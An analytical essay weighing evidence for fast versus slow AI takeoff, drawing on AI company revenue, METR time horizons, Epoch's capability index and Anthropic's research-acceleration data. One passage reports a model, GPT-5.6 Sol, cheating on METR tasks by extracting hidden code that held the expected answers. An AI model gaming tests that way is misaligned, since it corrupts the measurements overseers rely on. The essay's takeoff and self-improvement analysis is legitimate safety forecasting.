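Anthropic went public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* reports that its run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October. A run rate is recent sales scaled up to a full year, in this case from 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. The total is $131 billion, and the ratio is

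6 / (13 − 11.12) = 3.2

Someone who had already counted the first $1 billion in 2023 should multiply their odds by only 2.1 for the growth since then.

Christiano warned that revenue depends on unimportant accounting choices, and OpenAI soon provided an example. News reports in September 2026 put its annualized revenue at about $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the difference. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, and the higher figure came from an attempt to apply Anthropic's method to OpenAI. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) gives the higher figure as $68 billion. Using $68 billion raises the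 total to $149 billion but the likelihood ratio only to 3.3.

Run rates also exaggerate the revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's published figures imply that it took in about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, less than half its October run rate. Using that amount instead lowers the ratio only slightly, to 2.9, because the scale is logarithmic.

Christiano thought cost might be more reliable than revenue, especially if large companies use most of their AI internally. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The formula needs a yearly amount, and many of these payments run to 2045, so it would be a mistake to use the full total, which gives 5.7. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the year to September 2027.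 That is close to its revenue run rate, so cost and revenue give nearly the same answer here.

More growth will not change the answer quickly. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion. If Anthropic reaches that target and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, the ratio will be about 3.7. The ratio won't reach 6 until the total is $1 trillion.

### Other ranges

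The choice of range matters much more than the accounting. Christiano offered to raise the upper limit to $100 trillion because he didn't think slow takeoff was strictly established below that level. The table applies the same calculation to several ranges.

| Range where fast takeoff could begin | Ratio at $1 billion | Ratio at $131 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million to $1 trillion | 1.7 | 5.7 |
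| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2.1 |
| $100 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1.1 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 |

If a defender of fast takeoff always expected AI to earn at least $1 trillion first, revenue so far is no evidence against their view. It is only very weak evidence against the view of someone who spread the probability evenly over dollars, instead of factors of ten, from zero to $10 trillion. Revenue of $131 billion is only 1.3 per cent of the way to $10 trillion, so the ratio is 1.01. The logarithmic scale is a reasonable choice for a quantity this uncertain, but most of the strength of Christiano's argument comes from that choice.

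A factor of three also has little visible effect on someone who started out very confident. A person who gave fast takeoff 99 per cent would still give it 97. One commenter said this was why Yudkowsky's behaviour might not change even if he had taken the evidence fully into account. Christiano replied that a factor of two is about as much evidence as people usually get in such disputes, and that ten such factors bring a person from 99.9 per cent down to 50. He accepted that someone could still find fast takeoff more likely, but complained that its defenders did not acknowledge the evidence at all.

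### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes, who expected a fast takeoff, said that Christiano had attributed a prediction to him that he hadn't made. Byrnes thought that LLMs were not early versions of AGI and that no early version existed in 2023, so his belief in fast takeoff implied nothing about how much LLMs would earn. He argued that it was invalid to turn that lack of a prediction into an even spread from $10 million to $10 trillion.

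Byrnes compared his belief in fast takeoff to the conservation of energy. That law doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be silly to treat the law as implicitly spreading its probability from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then count the actual half-life, about 12 years, against it. A physicist would predict the half-life from other parts of nuclear physics, and a wrong prediction would give her no reason to doubt the conservation of energy. Similarly, Byrnes would forecast LLM revenue from what the systems can do, how he expects them to improve and how large the markets are. A wrong forecast wouldn't count against his belief in fast takeoff.

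Byrnes is right that Christiano can't choose Byrnes's probabilities for him. But a hypothesis that implies nothing about a measurement can still become less probable when a rival predicts the result correctly. Suppose a rival to energy conservation required tritium's half-life to be about 12 years, while everything else physicists knew left ten values equally likely. Measuring 12 years would then favour the rival by 10 to 1, although physicists would still reject it because the other evidence for energy conservation is overwhelming.

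A slow takeoff from today's kind of AI requires LLM revenue to pass $100 billion. If b is the chance that LLMs would earn that much even if they led nowhere near AGI, then revenue above $100 billion favors slow takeoff over that alternative by a likelihood ratio of 1/b.

| Chance that LLMs would earn this much anyway | Likelihood ratio for slow takeoff |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |

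This sets up the argument better than Christiano's range does, because it requires a probability that Byrnes could estimate. Christiano made a similar estimate later in the exchange. He thought that if deep learning wasn't going to transform the world, there was about a 25 per cent chance of seeing such rapid growth in revenue and investment, together with signs that deep learning could automate real mental work. He called that figure generous, and it implies a likelihood ratio of 4. He said that his own probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world had risen from 25 to 50 per cent, which triples the odds.

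### Where LLM revenue would stop

Christiano also replied that Byrnes could not separate his view of AGI from his view of LLMs. If AI systems that aren't AGI transform the world first, that is a slow takeoff, whatever happens later. So anyone who predicts a fast takeoff must believe that something will keep those systems from earning more than roughly $10 trillion a year.

AGI might arrive before AI revenue grows very large. If so, the time that passes without AGI is the main evidence, and revenue adds little. Suppose someone in 2023 gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, with the same risk every year. They would have given a 78 per cent chance of no AGI in the first three and a half years, so its absence over that period favours a rival who expected it by only about 1.3 to 1. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's view was closest to this one. On that reading, AI revenue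 can grow at any rate until AGI interrupts it, which could happen when AI is a ten-trillion-dollar industry but probably happens earlier.

Byrnes preferred a different answer, that LLMs might become about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press and then level off. That would be an enormous effect by ordinary standards, but AGI would still arrive in a world people today would recognise. Christiano asked him where the plateau would be. If it could be anywhere, revenue passing $10 billion and $100 billion is evidence against a plateau. If it had to be between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, he wanted to know what principle allowed revenue to reach the first figure but not the second.

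Byrnes answered that some of this range had never been in doubt. The translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using a bad machine translator, Babel Fish, in the 1990s. Nobody sensible would have ruled out AI short of AGI earning $1 billion. Christiano's theory obviously predicted that AI would become an industry of more than $1 billion, but its controversial prediction was that AI would pass $100 trillion. Byrnes thought that confirming the $1 billion prediction should hardly change anyone's mind.

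This is correct as a matter of probability. If everything up to $60 billion was obvious in advance, and Byrnes had spread his plateau evenly on a logarithmic scale from there to $10 trillion, reaching $131 billion would favour Christiano by only 1.2 to 1. But Byrnes admitted that he was guessing what people used to find obvious and had not checked what they said. Christiano denied that it had been obvious. He had not known beforehand whether a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers. Choosing a low starting point after the fact has the same defect as choosing a metric that way.

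Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what LLMs could do had to change their mind, but he didn't think the $1 billion figure added anything to that. It was tiny beside an information technology industry of more than $1 trillion, and he was surprised it was so low. That point is weaker now that two companies have combined run rates of more than a tenth of his figure for the whole industry.

He later spent some time working out where LLMs would level off, but kept most of the details private. In public he said only that he expected them mainly to assist skilled people instead of replacing them, and that he could be wrong, so his forecast can't be scored in dollars. He was more specific about the ability he thought was missing. An AGI would invent useful new concepts, notice contradictions in what it believed, and learn permanently from both, over and over without going astray. He thought LLMs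 could do a little of this but couldn't keep it up. Revenue is a very indirect measure of that ability, since customers will pay for a lot of work that doesn't need it.

A lasting plateau in AI revenue would also support Byrnes's view, and it could appear before any takeoff. In the story of Alice and Bob, by contrast, all the evidence before the end favours the same side. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't grow in October or November and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. But Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, so customers may have been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. Several years without growth in the industry's total revenue would be much harder for Christiano to explain.

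### A paradigm that earns almost nothing

Two years later, *Foom & Doom 1* set out in detail why the decisive system might have almost no revenue before takeoff. Byrnes estimates that once a new paradigm does anything that looks relevant to AGI, it might take 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. He reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on today's kind of AI, as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress.

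Byrnes's main reason, besides the simple core of intelligence that he expects researchers to find, is a difference in how the systems learn. LLMs get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, also leaves them with a natural ceiling near existing human knowledge. The brain-like system he envisions would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. Byrnes expects almost all the difficulty of building a brain-like system to come before the system impresses anyone.

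Christiano usually answers that developers would use extra speed, size and copying to make up for a weak design, so useful systems would appear well before superhuman ones. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a slow-to-remove bottleneck that lets a system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one, but one may still exist, since people often discover the bottlenecks in a new technology only when they try to build it.

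If he is right, the new paradigm would earn very little on the way:

- Until it could do things LLMs can't, hardly anyone would pay for it. As LLMs improve, this gets harder.
- It would need so little computing power that its developers would have no urgent need for income. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a system of human ability.
- An engineer who could prepare the current version for sale would do better to spend the time improving it.
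- The developers might hold it back while they studied it or because they had safety concerns.

Byrnes accepts that an early version might make money in robotics. Apart from that, he expects the technology to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, possibly without the developers ever releasing a product. Assuming, for illustration, that a person-year costs $1 million, a project of 30 person-years would cost $30 million, which is about 0.02 per cent of the two companies' combined run rates and too little to notice in any industry total.

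One researcher who replied to the essay thought the investment boom still counted against this picture. The gradual view had predicted huge investment in AI before superintelligence. Byrnes's view had made almost no prediction about it, and Yudkowsky, as this researcher remembered it, had expected no large economic effects beforehand. The researcher estimated the evidence at about 2 to 1 for the gradual view, but said this would make little difference to someone who was very confident. In the earlier formula, a ratio of 2 means the boom had about a 50 per cent chance of happening even if LLMs were a dead end. That seems reasonable, given how often investors have put large sums into technologies that later disappointed.

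The same researcher put the chance of an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3 per cent. In that version, a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. The researcher thought sudden large advances in general were more likely, and that more chips and more AI research made them more likely still. The boom can therefore be evidence against Byrnes's account of AI while raising the chance that somebody discovers what he is worried about.

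### How the category changes the evidence

Christiano recognised that his argument depended on which systems he counted. He wanted to include those whose economic value more than doubles when their computing power doubles. The table shows what his original formula gives for that category and two others.

| Systems that count | Yearly revenue | Likelihood ratio for slow takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
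| All information technology | More than $1 trillion | More than 6 |
| General AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic | About $131 billion | 3.2 |
| Brain-like AI as Byrnes describes it | Close to zero | 1 |

The first row is absurd because, by its reasoning, payroll software would have been strong evidence for slow takeoff before anyone had built an LLM. Byrnes made a similar point when he said that pocket calculators also automate mental work. But the row does show that a large number isn't enough, and someone also has to argue that the systems earning the money are relevant.

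If LLMs are early versions of the decisive system, that condition is met and the rest of Christiano's argument mostly holds. Under many versions of fast takeoff, the end could have come before AI revenue reached its current level. The evidence therefore counts against those versions, and only its strength depends on his guess about the range.

If LLMs are something else, the formula no longer applies to them, and the relevant revenue is the new paradigm's. That revenue could be close to zero today under both views, because a new technology starts with no sales even on a gradual path. How strongly LLM revenue counts as evidence then depends only on how likely LLMs were to earn this much anyway, which is why estimates of 2 or 4 to 1 rely heavily on personal judgment.

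Christiano's point about world impact holds under both his definition of takeoff and Byrnes's, but partly because the definitions differ. Byrnes called takeoff fast if explosive growth comes less than two years after it is widely known how AGI could work. LLMs could earn $20 trillion a year and transform the economy, and a separate paradigm could then go from obscurity to superintelligence in eighteen months. Christiano would have been right about how much AI would do beforehand, and Byrnes about where the decisive capability came from and how suddenly it arrived.

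The single-process hypothesis could also be true while Christiano's prediction of tens of trillions of dollars in revenue before superintelligence is wrong. Current revenue of $131 billion is about a tenth of one per cent of world output. It would have to grow 76-fold to reach $10 trillion, which would take more than six years if it doubled every year, or about four if it tripled. As a commenter pointed out in 2025, anyone who expects LLMs to reach superintelligence within two or three years is therefore probably predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's measure.

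## What AI capability measurements show about the process behind them

Tests of capability are a more direct guide than revenue to what AI systems can do, and scores on several of them have risen faster since 2024. Three hidden mechanisms could account for this:

- One steady process has been at work all along, and the apparent acceleration comes from noise or from changes to the tests.
- Developers added a new process around 2024, when they began using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success) to teach models to reason at length before they answer.
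- AI has begun to speed up AI research. Better systems then arrive sooner and speed up the research again.

None of these is the separate process that Byrnes expects, which might not affect any of the test results until very late. But the second is a recent case of a new process joining an old one, which makes it a useful check on how well the tests detect such a change.

### How METR measures a time horizon

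METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The version it adopted in January 2026 uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and that METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

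chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 82 per cent of one-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon is 1.2 hours.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work alone. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR timed had little background knowledge of each project, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the code.

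### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because early models all score close to zero and later ones close to 100 per cent. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which looks at several signs of faster progress, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of benchmarks at 37.

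The index borrows a method from the design of exams. In the version that Epoch uses for a related index of mathematics tests,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both their tests. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

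A capability scale has no natural unit, so whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the scale chosen. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) notes that a degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, whereas nothing guarantees that a point on a capability scale always means the same amount of improvement. Changing the scale can turn any rising curve into a straight line. For example, if a model's horizon is 1 hour one year and 2, 4 and 8 hours in the next three, progress accelerates when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings.

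People mostly measure AI progress in doublings of the time horizon or points on the ECI, and the two measures agree fairly well. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, the horizon grows exponentially when the ECI rises at a steady rate.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of speed in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent horizon, the index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola. One kind used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

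Epoch compared the curves by fitting each one to the data up to some date and measuring its prediction error over the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. Like a Bayes factor, this method penalizes curves flexible enough to fit noise, because the noise doesn't recur in the later data.

The two-line curve predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on each of these measures, several curves that accelerate continuously did about as well, and a feedback loop could produce one of those curves. So the result is strong evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about why.

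Epoch also warns that "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and companies devoted more computation to each answer. The two-line curve may also have had an unfair advantage, since people chose to divide the models that way after seeing reasoning models do well.

The break date is less precise than it looks. According to Todd, Epoch believes the faster ECI trend began in early 2024. OpenAI didn't preview o1, its first reasoning model, until that September. This looks like evidence that something else started the acceleration, but the method of dating can explain the gap. Suppose reasoning models brought a jump worth J years of earlier progress and then made progress m times as fast. If an analyst fits two straight lines that have to meet, they meet

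J / (m − 1) years before the real change

With a jump worth six months and a doubling of speed, the lines meet six months too early, in March 2024.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The difference between measures is a clue to the cause of the acceleration seen elsewhere. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so it should speed up progress in mathematics and programming most. A feedback loop that made all AI research faster would more likely speed up progress on every measure, though researchers might use the extra speed mainly to improve coding. But WeirdML results go back only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

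### Do the doubling times keep shrinking?

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged set of tasks. The table compares the resulting doubling times with those from the old tasks and with a later estimate. Yearly growth is calculated from the doubling times.

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to 2025 | Old, or old and new combined | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
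| Since 2023 | Old | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Old | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's report of November 2026 | Enlarged again | About 110 days | 10-fold |

The figures fall from 196 to 131 to 89 days. Because the periods overlap, a single speed-up would produce much the same pattern as continued acceleration. If horizons doubled every 200 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days for the next two years, the average doubling time would be 148 days since 2019, 110 since 2023 and 90 since 2024.

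Comparing periods that don't overlap is a better test. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, compared with about 210 historically. That looks like gradual acceleration, but each figure depends on only a few models. METR later fitted a trend to results on the old tasks, with some newer models added, and got a doubling time of 109 days for the whole period since 2024, shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year.

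Changing the tasks alone reduced the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models' abilities had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction, which METR describes in a post on modelling choices, lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier ones less. It barely changes the trend. A doubling time of 89 days gives about 8.2 doublings in two years. Cutting the last horizon by 20 per cent would remove only a third of a doubling, which would raise the average doubling time to about 92 days.

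The newest measurement is harder to reconcile with a feedback loop. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months in METR's November update. If a strong loop had been running since 2024, the doubling time should have fallen well below January's 89 days. It is slightly longer, and almost the same as the earlier figure from the old tasks. Because the two sets of tasks differ, the longer doubling time doesn't show that progress slowed, but there is no sign that doubling times keep shrinking.

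### Three ways to double a slope

Even a reliable change in slope can have more than one cause. Suppose a capability score rises by 10 points whenever effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows tenfold. The score could start to rise twice as fast for any of three reasons.

| Situation | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Points per tenfold gain | Points per year |
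| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 10 | 10 |
| More spending | 40-fold | 2.5-fold | 10 | 20 |
| Better methods | 4-fold | 25-fold | 10 | 20 |
| Tests that favour new models | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 20 | 20 |

The score rises by 20 points a year in each of the last three rows, so you can't distinguish them by the score alone, but they imply very different futures. No company can multiply its computation by 40 every year for long, whereas methods might keep improving. A rise caused by a change of tests is little evidence of progress outside those tests.

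Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example of this problem. It appeared to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the index. Todd considers four explanations: a fluke or catch-up after a period when Anthropic was behind, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that help with tasks of every length, and a feedback loop. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much bigger model, and a company can't make its models five times bigger every two months.

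Outside estimates put the same model roughly on the industry's existing trend. A commenter on Todd's post explained that those estimates converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale. If a developer was behind the field, its new model can be far above the developer's old trend and still be on the field's trend. Evidence of acceleration from one company therefore has to account for the possibility that the company was catching up.

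### What a feedback loop would look like

One sign of a loop would be that each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Another would be that capability grows faster than increases in researchers and computation can explain. A single improvement in methods can also produce the second sign for a while, so the second sign is much stronger evidence when the first is also present.

A simple model shows how long it could take to tell a loop from a one-off gain. Let y be the amount of progress, measured in years at the old speed. Under a loop, suppose that

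speed = e^(0.3y), which gives y = −ln(1 − 0.3t)/0.3

so each year's worth of progress raises the speed by about 35 per cent. The table compares this with steady progress and with a new process that doubles the speed after one year and has no further effect.

| Months | Steady progress | One-off doubling after a year | Feedback loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
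| 18 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 36 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |

The one-off doubling and the loop differ in total progress by about 2 per cent one year after the change and by more than 50 per cent after two years. The figures are invented, and I chose the loop's strength to make the two columns similar at first, but an observer who has seen only a year of faster progress would have much the same difficulty telling the two processes apart.

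AI assistance may not produce a strong feedback loop either. It could double the speed of research once, as programmers adopt it, and then add little more. Research also needs computation for experiments, and making researchers more productive doesn't supply it. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold increase in researchers' productivity makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

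In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, with people supervising the work. The index tracks the proposed mechanism more closely than a benchmark does, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude could also lead a quarter of the tasks without making the company's overall progress much faster, because researchers may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

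Anthropic has also set a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research, which is two years of progress in one year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in an August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, and it invited METR to check. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) METR examined internal data for 11 weeks and published its answer on 5 November.

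METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR judged more broadly that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

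This is the best public evidence for a feedback loop, because METR could look at some of the inputs. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. 80,000 Hours adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. The comparison period began in March 2024, so it also includes the arrival of reasoning models. The second mechanism would therefore have to have grown stronger to account for the whole change.

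The report has serious weaknesses as evidence, most of which METR acknowledges. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of what METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by how much. His reason is plausible, but readers still have to take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust.

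The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that someone using only public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The estimate in Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

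Catching up with rivals may also explain part of the increase. Naam argues that it explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration but leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't strictly contradict METR, which ruled out only an acceleration in training compute, since a company also spends money on staff, data and experiments. If the speed of research rose with the square root of those other inputs, for example, quadrupling them would double the speed without any help from AI.

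Staff reports can't establish how much AI has sped up progress. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and one person's productivity isn't the company's. Todd's figures allow a rough check. If a 1.6-fold gain in productivity makes progress 1.2 times as fast, and the same power law holds for larger gains, a 12-fold gain would make it 2.6 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the measured acceleration, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would require only a fourfold gain in productivity.

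So output at Anthropic has probably grown faster than at least one important input. It is much less certain that the speed will keep rising, since a year of roughly doubled speed fits a one-off gain about as well as a feedback loop. If the acceleration that began in October 2025 follows the invented model, we should be able to tell the two apart during 2027.

### Benchmarks and real research

A feedback loop requires AI to help with researchers' actual work. Using figures published by OpenAI and Google about their own staff's tasks, Naam finds far shorter time horizons than the benchmarks imply. At an 80 per cent success rate, he estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

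The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months, and real research would eventually show the same acceleration. Part of the gap also comes from how task length is defined, because an expert who knows a project can work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed.

More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark extrapolations predict. If so, benchmark progress overstates how much the loop has strengthened. But five months is a short period, and researchers may give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would keep its success rate low even as it became more useful.

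Naam and METR could both be right. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, and an assistant that reliably does hundreds of ten-minute tasks could save a great deal of time. AI would still need much longer time horizons to carry out the research by itself.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included work that a computer can't easily mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two examples. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is also hard to check automatically, so reinforcement learning may help with it less than with tasks a computer can mark.

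These failures fit the account in which reasoning training has sped up mainly the tasks with checkable answers. They also limit the loop for now, because somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth doing. But results from one date can't show how quickly the models are improving at judgement, and a score of zero useful designs can hide gradual progress because the measure is all-or-nothing.

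### When the tests run out

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. None of the tasks in the set it used until November takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of the tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what could be measured. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers more than 13 months of progress. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

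Near the limit, the shape of the fitted curve can cause a better performance to produce a shorter horizon. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which moved its halfway point towards longer tasks.

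Errors in the task lengths can also make progress appear to accelerate. When length estimates are noisy, the tasks rated longest are likely to be overestimates, so a model that reaches them gets too long a horizon. METR's rough guess is that correcting for this would reduce the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. An error of 30 per cent is about half a doubling. That is negligible over two years, but over six months, when we would expect about 1.7 doublings, it makes progress look 30 per cent faster.

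A different problem arose in June 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the model's 50 per cent horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
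| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The lowest and highest values are at least 4.5 doublings apart, or more than 16 months of progress at the current rate. METR didn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. That is reasonable for assessing one model, but a judgement that relies on the trend can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

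The software around a model can affect its score just as much. This software, called a harness, passes a test to the model, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. An observer who saw the second score a month after the first would infer a large advance, although the model was the same.

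This gap looks bigger or smaller depending on the scale. The best score when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March was 0.5 per cent, and the rise from there to 62.7 per cent is larger in percentage points than the difference between the two harnesses. On the log-odds scale that exam-style models like Epoch's use, the difference between the harnesses is slightly larger, if the scores are treated as success rates. The standard harness is better for comparisons over time, but Astra's memory features count as part of the system when the aim is to estimate what it can do in practice.

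### Measurements that could separate the mechanisms

The three mechanisms make different predictions about quantities that developers could measure now.

| Measurement | One steady process | New process around 2024 | Feedback loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed in successive six-month periods, on fixed tests | Constant | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising |
| Gain from reasoning training, starting from the same base model | Too small to change the trend | Explains most of the faster trend | Explains only part of it |
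| Computation and labour needed to reach a fixed score | Fall at a constant rate | Fall faster after 2024 | Fall faster with each generation of AI |
| Research speed with the newest AI, compared with an older one | Little difference | Little difference | A difference that grows with each generation |

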